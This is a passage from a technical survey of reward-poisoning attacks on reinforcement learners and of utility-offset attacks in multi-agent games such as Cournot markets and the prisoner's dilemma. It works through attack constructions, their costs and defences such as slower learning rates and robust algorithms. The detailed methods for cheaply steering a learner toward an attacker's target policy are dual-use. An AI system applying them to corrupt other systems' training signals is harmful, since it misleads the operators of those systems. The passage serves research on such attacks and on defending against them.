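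For example, suppose the rewards on the last step of an episode are 0.8 for a, 0.4 for b and 0.6 for the target. The attacker must leave the target's reward at 0.6, so the rewards for a and b must still add up to 1.2. Lowering a's reward to 0.5 raises b's to 0.7. The best the attacker can do is set all three rewards to 0.6.

The same geometry doesn't protect the learner against every target. An attacker who wants the learner to choose b, the worst action, can lower a's weight to 0. The reward then appears to be 0 for a and 0.2 for the coin toss, while it is still 0.4 for b.

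The rewards in one state can also limit an attack in another. Suppose the target policy visits two states on the last step, and its action earns a reward of 0.3 in the first and 0.7 in the second. Suppose also that an alternative action in the first state has the same features as the target action in the second. This alternative must also earn 0.7, and the attacker can't lower that without altering a reward on the target policy's own path. The largest margin is therefore 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. An attacker could still succeed by changing rewards on the path, but it would have to do so in nearly every episode, so the amount of tampering would be proportional to T.

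If every action in every state has its own feature, the linear MDP is equivalent to a table with one reward per entry. The attacker can then lower any reward without affecting the others. So the environment's resistance to the attack can depend on the features the learner uses to describe it.

### Tests on simulated control tasks

Real control tasks are rarely linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used neural networks to learn features that make each task approximately linear. Because this training is random, different runs give different features and so different versions of the same task. The test classed some versions as vulnerable and others as robust. For every task, they collected 100 vulnerable and 100 robust versions and attacked a learner in each version for up to 20,000 episodes.

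They measured success in two ways. First, they checked whether the attack's cumulative changes to the rewards grew sublinearly, by fitting a straight line to the totals from the first 500 episodes and seeing whether later totals stayed below it. Second, they checked the learner's final behaviour, for example whether Half-Cheetah's average speed was negative. The table shows how often each measure agreed with the test's prediction.

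| Task | Attacker's aim | Vulnerable: cost levelled off | Vulnerable: aim achieved | Robust: cost did not level off | Robust: aim not achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Run backwards | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | Climb the opposite hill | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold at 90 degrees | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The test was most reliable when it predicted vulnerability. In 12 of the 100 versions of MountainCar that it predicted were robust, the car still spent most of its time on the wrong side of its starting point, the left. This may be because the features only approximate the task, or because the behaviour measure is easier to satisfy than the theory's definition of success. A car can spend most of its time on the left without matching the target policy at every step.

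The selection of environments also makes the robust cases harder to interpret. The researchers stopped the feature training early and adjusted its settings by hand to get enough robust and vulnerable environments. They note that the features become more alike as training converges. The results therefore don't show how often a fully trained system would resist attack.

Errors in the features matter more than errors elsewhere. In artificial linear MDPs, noise in the reward weights rarely changed the prediction when ε\* was above 0.1 or below −0.1. When ε\* was closer to zero, accuracy fell to 60% at the highest noise level. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the sign of ε\*, but even a little noise in the features often did. In the robot experiments, neural networks had to estimate the features.

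### Attacking an unfamiliar environment

The attacker in the theorem knows the features, the reward weights and the transition probabilities. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also designed a two-stage attack for an attacker that knows only the features. For roughly the first √T episodes, this attacker replaces rewards, including those on the target policy's own path, to steer the learner towards that policy. It uses the true rewards from these episodes to estimate the target policy's Q-values. It then calculates penalties that make every alternative look worse, and applies them whenever the learner deviates from the target policy. It also corrects the target's rewards, by a limited total amount, to offset the false ones it gave earlier.

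The total cost is at most about

d^(3/2) H^(5/2) S T^(3/4),

where S is the number of states, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last factor is about 32,000 for a million episodes, but the others can be much larger. With 10 features, 10 steps and 20 states, the size of the artificial problems, they multiply to 200,000. An attacker that changed every reward by 1 would pay 10T, and the bound falls below that only after about 10¹⁷ episodes. It establishes how the cost grows in the long run and says little about the cost of a realistic attack.

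The bound also assumes that the learner is of a particular kind and that both stages succeed. If the attacker can't find suitable penalties, the environment may still be vulnerable to a different attack.

A more basic limit is that the target action's Q-value must exceed every alternative's by a fixed margin in every state on the path. A robot can apply a slightly different force, with nearly the same features and therefore nearly the same Q-value. If actions are continuous, no action can have a positive margin over all the others, so a practical test has to compare a finite selection. An attacker who only wants the robot to run backwards wouldn't care about such small differences. The researchers extended the program to allow several acceptable actions in each state, provided that all the resulting policies visit the same states. Otherwise the attacker has to test each policy separately.

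### Earlier attacks and their limits

In 2019, Ma and colleagues studied an attacker who edits a stored log before a learner trains on it. Their main learner estimates the reward and transition probabilities separately for each action in each state, then calculates the best policy. They proved that if the log includes every action in every state, the attacker can make this learner adopt any policy by changing only the rewards.

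The proof starts from the desired Q-values and derives the rewards that produce them. It gives the target action in each state a Q-value of ε and every other action a Q-value of 0. By the Bellman equation, the rewards must then be (1 − γ)ε for target actions and −γε for the others. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, these rewards are 0.1 and −0.9.

An attacker can usually succeed with much smaller changes. Ma and colleagues used a convex program to find them, measuring the size of a change as the square root of the sum of its squares. In a vehicle simulation, the learner used 400 records to learn to drive to a certain point. A change of size 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards, made it drive close to a different point. In a grid world, the program made larger changes to rewards near the start, because those rewards contribute more to the Q-values.

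In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who changes rewards while the agent is learning, and they limited the size Δ of each change instead of the total. Their victim uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q-values and updates one entry after every step. They proved that an attacker can't permanently shift any entry by more than Δ/(1 − γ).

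In the two-state world, an attack can shift each Q-value by at most 10Δ, and the true Q-values differ by 1. If Δ is below 0.05, each Q-value shifts by less than 0.5, so the agent eventually learns to stay despite the attack. Zhang and colleagues proved that an attack can succeed once Δ exceeds (1 + γ)/2 times that difference, which is 0.95 here. Their theorems don't cover values of Δ between 0.05 and 0.95, but in this world constant changes just above 0.5 are enough to make the reward for moving slightly higher than the reward for staying.

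They also showed that seeing the learner's Q-table helps the attacker. An attack whose offsets depend only on the state and action may have to wait for random exploration to reach remote states, which can take a number of steps exponential in the number of states. An adaptive attack, which also uses the Q-table, can set rewards that steer the agent to each target state, where the attacker wants to change its behaviour, starting with the most distant. This takes a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, but it may need larger offsets and is fast only when there are few target states. With two actions and a 10% exploration rate, one factor in the time bound rises from 20 for one target state to 8,000 for three.

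*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who can change either the rewards or the transition probabilities. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses its results to show that attacking through rewards takes about √T total manipulation when the learner has near-optimal regret. Changing only the transitions works under certain conditions. In 2021, Rakhsha and colleagues dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm. Their attacker faces L learners, and Rangi and colleagues put the total manipulation at about T log L + L√T, which averages to about √T per learner when there are enough learners.

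Rangi and colleagues showed that an attacker who doesn't know the environment can also impose any policy on a single learner with total tampering of about √T, provided that the false rewards can be arbitrarily low. If every reward must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker cannot impose some policies.

A two-step task shows why. The agent turns left or right into a room, then acts once more. The attacker wants it to turn left, which gives a reward of 0.1, and then take an action that gives another 0.1. If the agent turns right, the target action in that room gives 0.9. Suppose the attacker may change a reward only when the agent departs from the target policy. The attacker can reduce the reward for turning right to 0, but it can't change the 0.9 for the target action that follows, so turning right still gives 0.9 in total, compared with 0.2 for turning left.

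The rules used by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues are more permissive here, because the target policy never enters the right-hand room. The attacker could set every reward in that room to 0 and succeed. But if a left turn led to the right-hand room even one time in ten, the target policy would sometimes enter it and the attack would fail.

Rangi and colleagues overcame the problem by letting the attacker also override actions. Whenever the agent departs from the target policy, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. An agent that tries to turn right ends up in the left-hand room with a total of 0.1, so turning left looks better. The attack needs about √T reward changes and √T overridden actions, and both numbers are larger when the target policy's rewards are small.

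### Defences

Zhang and colleagues' lower threshold suggests designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. If the reward for staying in the two-state world were 10 instead of 1, the Q-values would be 100 and 90, and the agent would be safe from reward changes of up to 0.5 per step. This helps only if the attacker's limit doesn't grow with the rewards.

A defender may be able to reason about what the rewards were before an attacker altered them. An attacker who makes the smallest sufficient change stops once the target policy outperforms the others by the intended margin, so actions that trail the target by exactly that margin are suspicious. In *Defense against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic consider all the original rewards that could have led to the observed ones under such an attack, and choose the policy that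 does best in the worst case. If the attacker minimises the sum of squared changes, this policy's expected reward is at least as high under the original rewards as under the poisoned ones. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who makes larger changes than necessary.

The defender may not know the attacker's margin, and the attacker may vary it. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) treats the choice of defence setting as a bandit problem repeated over many rounds. According to *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026), the resulting algorithms have sublinear regret. Regret is measured against the best fixed setting in hindsight, so the guarantee is weak if even that setting defends poorly.

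Corruption-robust reinforcement learning assumes a limit on how much the attacker can change, but nothing about what the attacker wants. Rangi and colleagues report that BARBAR-RL, an algorithm by Chen and colleagues (2021), has regret of about √T + C² when the attacker changes rewards and transitions by C in total and can see the learner's actions. Like the similar guarantee for bandits, this one is useless once C reaches about √T. Rangi and colleagues used the same result to show that their combined attack makes about as little change as a successful attack can, because an attack with a total change much smaller than √T would fail against BARBAR-RL.

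Tashman and Cherkaoui consider many theoretical defences too slow for their application, an agent that controls a reflecting surface to improve wireless signals. They cap extreme rewards and filter out statistically unusual ones. This maintained the network's performance under attack in simulations, but it has no general guarantee. Capping doesn't stop an attacker from replacing a good reward with an ordinary 0. But it limits the attacker to bounded rewards, and Rangi and colleagues proved that such an attacker can't impose some target policies without also controlling the agent's actions.

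## Offsetting one player's utility in a market game

In a market, a firm's competitors are also learning, and each firm's profit depends on what the others do. An attacker who misleads one firm about its profit can therefore change the behaviour of all of them. Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, designed an attack that adds an offset to the utility one player observes and moves the game to a different equilibrium. They proved that it works in a broad class of games, with a total offset that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

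### Two firms in a Cournot market

If n firms sell the same product in a Cournot market and firm i produces xᵢ units, firm i's profit is

uᵢ = xᵢ(a − b(x₁ + … + xₙ)) − cxᵢ,

where a is the price if nobody produces anything, b is how much each extra unit lowers the price, and c is the cost of making a unit. Yao and colleagues use a = 10, b = 0.05 and c = 1 in their main experiments.

Suppose there are only two firms, with outputs x and y. If each makes 60 units, the price is 10 − 0.05 × 120 = 4, so each earns 3 per unit and 180 in all. The first firm's best response, its most profitable output given the other's, is 90 − y/2. The second firm's is 90 − x/2. Only (60, 60) satisfies both, so it is the Nash equilibrium. (The experiments capped each firm's output at 50. The two-firm example assumes there is room for more.)

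The firms can learn without knowing these formulas. Under bandit feedback, each firm observes only its own profit after each round. It can vary its output slightly at random and move in the direction that seems to raise its profit.

### Games in which independent learners converge

Cournot markets belong to a class called strongly monotone games. Let vᵢ(x) be player i's marginal utility, meaning how fast its utility rises as it increases its own action. A game is strongly monotone if there is a positive constant β such that, for any two joint choices x and x′,

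Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)(vᵢ(x′) − vᵢ(x)) ≤ −β‖x′ − x‖².

Roughly, each player's marginal utility falls as they raise their own action, and this effect outweighs the influence players have on each other. Such a game has only one Nash equilibrium, and the players get closer to it if they all keep taking small steps in the direction that raises their own utility.

In the two-firm market, if the outputs differ by p and q, the left-hand side is −0.05(p² + q² + (p + q)²). This is at most −0.05(p² + q²), so β = 0.05. Yao and colleagues give 2b, or 0.1, which is too large because with p = 1 and q = −1, the left-hand side is −0.1 and the squared distance is 2, a ratio of only 0.05 in magnitude. The error doesn't affect whether their attack works in this market.

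Many algorithms for these games have last-iterate convergence, which means that the players' actual choices approach the equilibrium. A weaker guarantee covers only the average of those choices. For example, two firms whose outputs swing between 50 and 70 forever would average 60 without settling there. The attack relies on last-iterate convergence because its offset depends on the outputs in each round. If the outputs kept swinging, the attacker would have to keep altering profits.

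Last-iterate convergence can be slower than convergence of average play. According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026), the best rate in two-player zero-sum games with bandit feedback is t^(−1/2) for average play but t^(−1/3) in expectation for the last round. After a million rounds, these rates are 0.001 and 0.01. The paper gives an algorithm that reaches t^(−1/2) in the last round if the players can see each other's actions.

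Yao and colleagues study algorithms whose expected squared distance from equilibrium after t rounds is at most a constant times t^(−2α), so a larger α means faster convergence. The fastest, MD-SCB by Ba and colleagues, has α = 1/4, which they report is the best possible under bandit feedback. An earlier algorithm, MAMD by Bravo and colleagues, has α = 1/6.

### Building the offset

The attacker picks one firm as the victim and makes its most profitable output appear δ units lower than it is. With δ = 10, a victim that produces x units is shown the profit it would have earned by producing x + 10. This shifts the victim's profit curve 10 units to the left, so its best response appears to be 80 − y/2 instead of 90 − y/2.

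Sliding the curve would be enough to mislead the victim, but the attacker would have to add 5 in every round, or 5 million over a million rounds. This is because the victim, playing the false best response, would observe the profit of the true best response, which is bδ² = 5 higher than its actual profit. The attacker therefore also lowers the whole curve by 5. This doesn't change which output looks best, but the true and false curves now cross at the false best response, so the offset there is zero.

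For a general game, with x₋ₖ standing for the other players' actions and BR for victim k's true best response to them, the false utility is

ũₖ(xₖ, x₋ₖ) = uₖ(xₖ + δ, x₋ₖ) + Δ(x₋ₖ),

Δ(x₋ₖ) = uₖ(BR − δ, x₋ₖ) − uₖ(BR, x₋ₖ).

In a Cournot market, Δ is always −bδ², and the offset ũₖ − uₖ simplifies to 2bδ(BR − δ − xₖ). With b = 0.05 and δ = 10, the factor 2bδ is 1, so the offset equals the false best response minus the victim's output. The table shows what the victim observes when the other firm produces 66.7 units.

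| Victim's output | True profit | Offset | Observed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.7 | 140.6 | +10 | 150.6 |
| 46.7 | 155.6 | 0 | 155.6 |
| 56.7 | 160.6 | −10 | 150.6 |

The victim settles on 46.7 units. It could earn more by producing 56.7, but it observes a lower profit whenever it tries. The rival expands in response to the victim's lower output, and the two best responses, 80 − y/2 for the victim and 90 − x/2 for the rival, now intersect at about (46.7, 66.7).

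| | Without the attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's output | 60 | 46.7 |
| Rival's output | 60 | 66.7 |
| Price | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| Victim's profit | 180 | 155.6 |
| Rival's profit | 180 | 222.2 |

The attacker never alters anything the rival observes. The rival does better because its competitor holds back, while buyers pay more. The rival would therefore have a motive to arrange the attack.

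A negative δ makes the victim produce too much. With δ = −10, the equilibrium moves to (73.3, 53.3), and the victim's true profit rises to about 196 while the rival's falls to 142. Producing 73.3 units isn't the victim's best response to 53.3, but the rival cuts its output because the victim keeps producing that much. So a firm might gain by feeding its own learning algorithm false profit figures.

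*On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) applies this idea to games with finitely many actions and to learning rules that depend only on a player's own actions and the utilities it receives. If one player applies such a rule to transformed utilities, play proceeds exactly as if everyone were following the rules honestly in a game where that player had those utilities. The paper also gives an example in which a player exploits a rule designed to maximise the players' total welfare.

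### What the attack costs

The attack works because the false game is also strongly monotone, so algorithms that converge in the true game converge in the false one too. To keep the false game strongly monotone, Yao and colleagues require that ‖δ‖ be less than β/L, where L measures how quickly the curvature of the victim's utility changes as the players change their actions. In a Cournot market the curvature is constant, so L is zero and the condition allows any δ. In a Tullock contest, where each player's chance of winning a prize depends on their share of the total effort, the permitted δ shrinks as the number of players grows.

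Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that the equilibrium moves by at least β‖δ‖ divided by the largest value of a measure of how strongly the players' actions affect all the marginal utilities. The actual shift can be much larger. For the two firms, the bound is 0.05 × 10/0.15, or about 3.3, while the distance between (60, 60) and (46.7, 66.7) is 14.9.

As the players approach the false equilibrium, the offset shrinks towards zero. To bound its total size, Yao and colleagues separate rounds in which play is close to the false equilibrium from the increasingly rare rounds in which it isn't. In the close rounds the offset is at most proportional to the distance, and in the others they use the largest offset possible. Choosing the best dividing line gives an expected total of order

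T^(1 − 2α/3).

The total offset grows with the number of rounds raised to the power 5/6 for MD-SCB and 8/9 for MAMD. Leaving out constants, the total for MD-SCB is about 100,000 over a million rounds, an average of 0.1 per round. Attacking a bandit algorithm takes a far smaller total change, which grows only logarithmically, but the average offset per round in the market game still tends to zero.

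A simple calculation gives a better bound for the Cournot market. With two firms and δ = 10, the offset is at most about 1.12 times the distance from the false equilibrium at any distance, so the far rounds don't need separate treatment. The expected distance shrinks like t^(−α), so the total offset grows no faster than T^(1 − α). For MD-SCB, this lowers the exponent from 5/6 to 3/4 and the estimated total over a million rounds to about 32,000.

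### If the attacker leaves

At the false equilibrium the offset is zero, so it might seem that the attacker could leave. But the victim would then soon discover that it can do better. The figures in this example are calculations from the profit formula, not results of an experiment. At (46.7, 66.7), the victim's true marginal profit is

9 − 0.1 × 46.7 − 0.05 × 66.7 = 1,

so producing one more unit would raise its profit by nearly 1. While the attacker was present, any such increase would have been cancelled by a negative offset.

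If the firms took turns choosing their exact best responses, they would return to equilibrium quickly. The victim would raise its output to 56.7, then 59.2, then 59.8, while the rival's fell to 61.7, 60.4 and 60.1. Learning algorithms usually return more slowly because they take smaller steps as time passes. Suppose the attacker leaves after 10,000 rounds, and each firm then follows its true marginal profit with steps of size 20/t. The victim produces about 54.6 units by round 20,000 and about 59 by round 100,000. The effect of a longer attack would also wear off, but more slowly, because the steps would be smaller by the time the attack ended.

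An attacker who only wants to delay convergence can take advantage of this. Yao and colleagues consider one who attacks for an initial period and then stops, and they measure the damage by summing the squared distances from the true equilibrium over all T rounds. Without an attack, that sum grows like √T for the fastest algorithm. An attack lasting slightly longer than √T rounds makes it grow faster, with changes that total slightly more than T^(5/12). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the attacker would attack for a little over 1,000 rounds and make changes totaling a little over 300.

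### Slower learning as a defence

Yao and colleagues also proved that players can resist any attack on their utilities, including attacks on several players at once, if they learn slowly enough and know how fast the attacker's total budget can grow. The defence changes only MD-SCB's learning rate, which shrinks like t^(−ϕ). The fastest version uses ϕ = 1/2.

A slower schedule helps because the algorithm estimates marginal utility by making a small random change to its action and dividing the observed utility by the size of the change. This also divides any offset in the utility, so the offset distorts the estimate more when the change is smaller. The changes shrink like t^(−(1 − ϕ)/2). Leaving out constants, they have shrunk to 0.1 after 10,000 rounds with ϕ = 0.5, so an offset of 1 shifts the estimate by 10. With ϕ = 0.9, they are still 0.63, and the same offset shifts the estimate by only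 1.6. However, larger changes keep the players further from the equilibrium.

If the total corruption grows no faster than T^ρ, the best choice is ϕ = (2/3)(ρ + 1/2), and the expected squared distance shrinks like T^(−2(1 − ρ)/3).

| Total corruption | Best ϕ | Squared distance from equilibrium | After a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T^0.25 | 0.50 | T^(−1/2) | 0.001 |
| T^0.50 | 0.67 | T^(−1/3) | 0.01 |
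| T^0.75 | 0.83 | T^(−1/6) | 0.1 |
| T^0.90 | 0.93 | T^(−1/15) | 0.4 |

Corruption up to T^0.25 doesn't slow the fastest version. With ρ = 0.9, the players still converge in theory, but they make little progress in any realistic number of rounds.

With its fastest schedule, MD-SCB still converges to the true equilibrium as long as the corruption grows more slowly than T^0.75. The utility-shifting attack needs at most T^0.83. The theorems don't cover the outcome between these two rates. More generally, a version with speed α tolerates corruption that grows more slowly than T^(1 − α), and the attack succeeds with T^(1 − 2α/3). At α = 0.05, these exponents are 0.95 and 0.97. Faster convergence therefore makes players easier to mislead, as it does for a single bandit learner.

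The calculation above gives a sufficient exponent of 1 − α for Cournot markets, the same as the tolerated exponent, so the gap there seems to come from how Yao and colleagues bounded the total corruption. They leave open which attack needs the least corruption in general, which algorithm is most robust, and whether an attacker benefits from seeing the algorithm before designing the attack.

The theory establishes a trade-off between speed and robustness among versions of MD-SCB, but not for every algorithm. MAMD is slower than the fastest version of MD-SCB, yet its guarantee covers corruption only up to T^(2/3). According to that guarantee, MAMD is also most robust at its fastest setting.

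Players who don't know the attacker's budget could lower their learning rate only when their feedback looks suspicious. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) has such a safeguard. If every player follows its algorithm and observes the exact expected utility of each action, each player's regret stays below a constant, however many rounds they play. If the utilities are adversarial, the safeguard lowers the learning rate, which gives the best possible regret guarantee for that case. But low regret on poisoned utilities doesn't imply that the players are near the true equilibrium.

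### Markets with 10, 50 and 100 firms

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on markets of 10, 50 and 100 firms, all using MD-SCB, for up to about 17,500 rounds. They attacked one firm with δ = 10 and averaged the results over 20 simulations. The firms kept approaching the true equilibrium without the attack, but their distance from it levelled off under attack. The total offset the attacker applied grew more and more slowly, and it was smallest against the fastest version of the algorithm, as the theory predicts.

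For ten firms, the plotted total costs run into the hundreds of thousands. A total of 200,000 would average about 11 per round, compared with a firm's equilibrium profit of only 13.4. Most of the cost probably comes from the early rounds, when outputs are far from any equilibrium.

The shift was smaller in larger markets, which Yao and colleagues say agrees with their theory. But their theorem gives only a lower bound on the shift, and that bound falls roughly as 1/n. In a Cournot market where outputs could take any value, the victim's output would fall by exactly 2δn/(n + 1), which grows with n, and every other firm's would rise by 2δ/(n + 1). With δ = 10, the victim's output would fall by 18.2 units in a market of 10 firms and 19.8 in a market of 100.

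But a firm can't produce a negative amount, and the equilibrium output in these markets is already low. The next table compares the calculated shifts with and without a floor of zero on output. The distance combines the changes in all the firms' outputs.

| Firms | Output per firm at the true equilibrium | Victim's output under attack, no floor | Distance moved, no floor | Distance moved, floor at zero |
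|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.4 | −1.8 | 19.0 | 17.1 |
| 50 | 3.5 | −16.1 | 19.8 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 1.8 | −18.0 | 19.9 | 1.8 |

Output can't fall below zero, which is enough to explain why the shift was smaller with more firms. The attack pushes the victim's output to zero in all three markets, and a firm that was producing only 1.8 units can't drop by more than that. This is still the worst possible result for the victim, since it earns nothing.

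The floor also undermines the cost guarantee. The offset disappears only if the victim can reach the false best response. With ten firms, the false best response is −1, so the victim stops at 0 and the attacker has to keep applying an offset of −1 every round. With 100 firms, the offset stays at about −9. The total cost then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, although this would be hard to see in a plot dominated by large early offsets. An attacker could avoid the problem by choosing a smaller δ, at most 90/n here, which is 9 for ten firms and 0.9 for 100.

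In another set of simulations, Yao and colleagues used δ = −10, which makes the victim produce more. The floor can't affect these results, because the victim's output should rise to about 35 units among 10 firms and 22 among 100, both within the cap of 50. The formula predicts nearly the same shift in every market, slightly larger with more firms, but they again report that the shift shrank as the number of firms grew. Incomplete convergence might explain this, but neither the floor nor a lower bound can.

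They also found that this attack reduced social welfare in the ten-firm market. By the profit formula, the firms' total profit falls from 134 to 120, but the victim's profit rises from 13.4 to 25.1. The results were similar when firms had different costs.

Attacking more firms mainly gives the attacker more control over the result. In the two-firm market, an attacker who wants the victim to produce 50 units and the other firm to stay at 60 can use δ = 10 on the victim and δ = 5 on the other firm, which would otherwise expand. In a Cournot market, the attacker can move the firms' outputs in any direction, provided the resulting outputs are possible. Misleading every firm in the same direction has little effect. If the attacker used δ = 10 on all ten firms, each would reduce its output by only 1.8 units, because each firm has an incentive to produce more when the others cut back.

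### What the attacker has to know and see

The attacker needs to know the victim's utility function, but not the other players'. It must also see every player's action before choosing the offset, which makes this strong corruption, as in the setting of Di and Gu.

In a Cournot market, the attacker can manage with less. The market price P reveals the total output, and the offset can be written as

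δ(P − c − bx − 2bδ),

where x is the victim's output. Someone with access to the victim's accounts would therefore need to know only the price, the victim's output and cost per unit, and b.

Small errors in this knowledge can add up over many rounds. If the attacker thinks the victim's cost per unit is 1.1 instead of 1, every offset is too low by 0.1 × 10 = 1. The victim still moves to the same false equilibrium, because subtracting a constant doesn't change which output looks best. But the attacker subtracts 1 in every round, even after the victim has settled, so the total size of its changes is no longer sublinear in the number of rounds. Yao and colleagues suggest that future attacks could learn the victim's utility from observed play. Such an attack would need estimates that keep improving.

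Requiring profits to stay within a believable range wouldn't necessarily stop the attack. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* shows that, with several learners as with one, poisoning rewards alone can fail if the altered average rewards must stay within the original range. But in the Cournot market with δ = 10, the highest profit the victim can observe is 5 below the highest it could actually earn, so an upper limit has no effect. A lower limit could interfere with the large negative offsets the attacker uses when the victim produces far too much.

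A firm could also check its reported profit against its sales and costs. Checks during the early rounds would reveal large discrepancies, but once the firm has settled at the false equilibrium, the reported profit is almost correct. To expose the attack then, the firm would need to try a noticeably different output and verify the profit from that round.

Total corruption grows sublinearly only under the strong measure, which counts the offset on the action taken. The weak measure counts the size of the largest planned offset. When the rival produces 66.7 units and the victim can choose anything from 0 to 100, the planned offsets range from +46.7 to −53.3, so corruption under the weak measure would be at least 53 in every such round, even if the victim never left the false equilibrium.

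A competitor may be able to mislead the victim without altering its feedback. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (2026) shows that in strongly monotone games, a player who obtains noisy information about an opponent's random test changes can use it to steer everyone towards a "deceptive" equilibrium. Suppose the rival in the two-firm market raises its output by half a unit whenever the victim tests one extra unit, and lowers it when the victim tests a reduction. The price then falls more than usual when the victim tests higher output, so expanding looks less profitable than it is. The calculated equilibrium is 45 units for the victim and 67.5 for the rival, close to the result of the poisoning attack, even though every profit the victim observes is genuine.

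### Learning rules designed for corruption

Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games*, designed algorithms for players with finitely many actions who observe the expected utility of every action after each round, including those they didn't take. The algorithms allow two kinds of corruption: players may depart from the strategies their algorithms suggest, and the utilities they observe may be altered. The amount of either kind doesn't have to be known in advance.

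Each player uses optimistic follow-the-regularized-leader, which favours the actions that have done best so far but keeps some randomness. It counts the most recent round twice, the second time as a prediction of the next round. The prediction is usually good when everyone learns this way, because the other players change their strategies only gradually. In a two-player zero-sum game without corruption, if both players use this method, each player's regret stays below a constant that depends only on the number of actions. To cope with corruption, the algorithm lowers its learning rate when the observed utilities fluctuate.

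Earlier algorithms switched to a cautious mode once the opponent seemed to be departing from its suggested strategies. Their regret could then grow like √T even if the departures were brief. With the new algorithm, if the opponent's departures add up to Ĉ, the player's regret grows by only about √Ĉ. The player's own departures add their full total to its regret. Leaving out constants and logarithms, departures totalling 10,000 add 100 to the regret if they are the opponent's and 10,000 if they are the player's own. Tsuchiya and colleagues proved that no algorithm can entirely avoid either kind of loss.

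When utilities are altered, the guarantee depends on which utilities are used to measure regret. If only the player's observations are altered, as in the Cournot attack, regret is measured with the true utilities and can grow in proportion to the total alteration C̃. If the player actually receives the altered utilities, regret is measured with those and grows only like √C̃.

Under these guarantees, an attack with a total alteration of T^(5/6) in a zero-sum game would fail. Average regret would fall at least as fast as T^(−1/6), up to constants, so average play would still approach a true Nash equilibrium. This doesn't contradict the attack by Yao and colleagues, which needs little alteration because its victim sees only the result of the action it took. The guarantees apply to players that see the utility of every action. Such a player would notice that its true best response is better unless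 the attacker altered that response's utility in every round. Tsuchiya and colleagues therefore measure the largest alteration to any action's utility, which is close to the weak measure.

For games with more players or without opposed interests, the algorithm leads towards a correlated equilibrium, in which players act as if following recommendations from a shared source and none can gain by systematically replacing one recommended action with another. The guarantee has the same general form, with an extra logarithmic term. It describes average play and is weaker than convergence to a Nash equilibrium.

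Zhou, Dong and Wang (2025), in *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest*, proved a stronger form of convergence for players who depart from their algorithms. In zero-sum games and some related games, the players' actual strategies still approach the set of Nash equilibria if each player's total departure stays finite over an endless game. If the equilibria are isolated points, the strategies converge to one of them. The result covers changes to strategies but not to utilities, and it doesn't apply when the total departure grows without bound, even slowly.

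All of these algorithms need to know roughly how large utilities can be. Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito (2026) removed that requirement in *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games*. In two-player zero-sum games, their algorithm keeps the protection against corruption, and its regret without corruption is proportional to the range of the payoffs. In games with more players, their algorithm also learns quickly without knowing the range, but it lacks the square-root guarantee against corruption. Part of the difficulty is that the algorithm combines several learners whose utilities can have very different scales, so it has to clip observations much larger than earlier ones.

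## Changing payoffs so that a false equilibrium appears

The Cournot attack alters one firm's observed profit and leaves the other firms to react. Someone who can alter every player's payoffs has more control and can often choose the action each player ends up taking. A designer can alter the payoffs while the players learn from live play, or an attacker can alter them beforehand by editing a log of past games that the players will learn from.

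### Redesigning a game during play

*Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) studies a designer who can replace a game's payoff table before each round. The players use no-regret algorithms, and each observes only its own payoff. The designer picks a target action for each player and wants all of them to take those actions in nearly every round, while the total change to the payoffs they actually receive grows sublinearly with the number of rounds. Changes to the rest of the table don't count toward this total.

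One of their examples is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners either stays silent or betrays the other. The table shows one prisoner's losses, such as years in prison, so lower numbers are better. The other prisoner's losses follow the same pattern.

| | Original, other silent | Original, other betrays | Redesigned, other silent | Redesigned, other betrays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
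| **Stay silent** | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Betray** | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |

In the original game, each prisoner does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and each loses 4. The designer, a mafia boss in this story, wants both to stay silent. Under the redesigned losses, silence is better by 0.5 if the other prisoner is silent and by 2.5 if the other betrays. The loss when both are silent is still 2, so the designer no longer alters their losses once the prisoners have learned to stay silent.

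In the general method for M players, the designer starts from each player's loss when everyone takes the target action. If only d players take it, each of them loses (1 − d/M)ρ less than this starting value, and each of the others loses (d/M)ρ more. Here ρ is the margin between the target losses and the limits of the allowed range. Each player then loses (1 − 1/M)ρ less by taking the target action, whatever the other players do. For the prisoners, ρ is 1. The designer can keep an original loss that already favours the target more strongly, such as the 4 for mutual betrayal.

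Each betrayal now adds at least 0.5 to a prisoner's regret, so if each prisoner's regret is 1,000 after a million rounds, both stayed silent in at least 996,000 of them. In a round with one betrayal, the designer changes the losses by a total of 5, adding 1.5 to one prisoner's loss and taking 3.5 off the other's. In simulations, both prisoners stayed silent in 85% of 10,000 rounds, 98% of a million and 99% of ten million. The average total change per round fell from 0.71 to 0.09 and then to 0.03.

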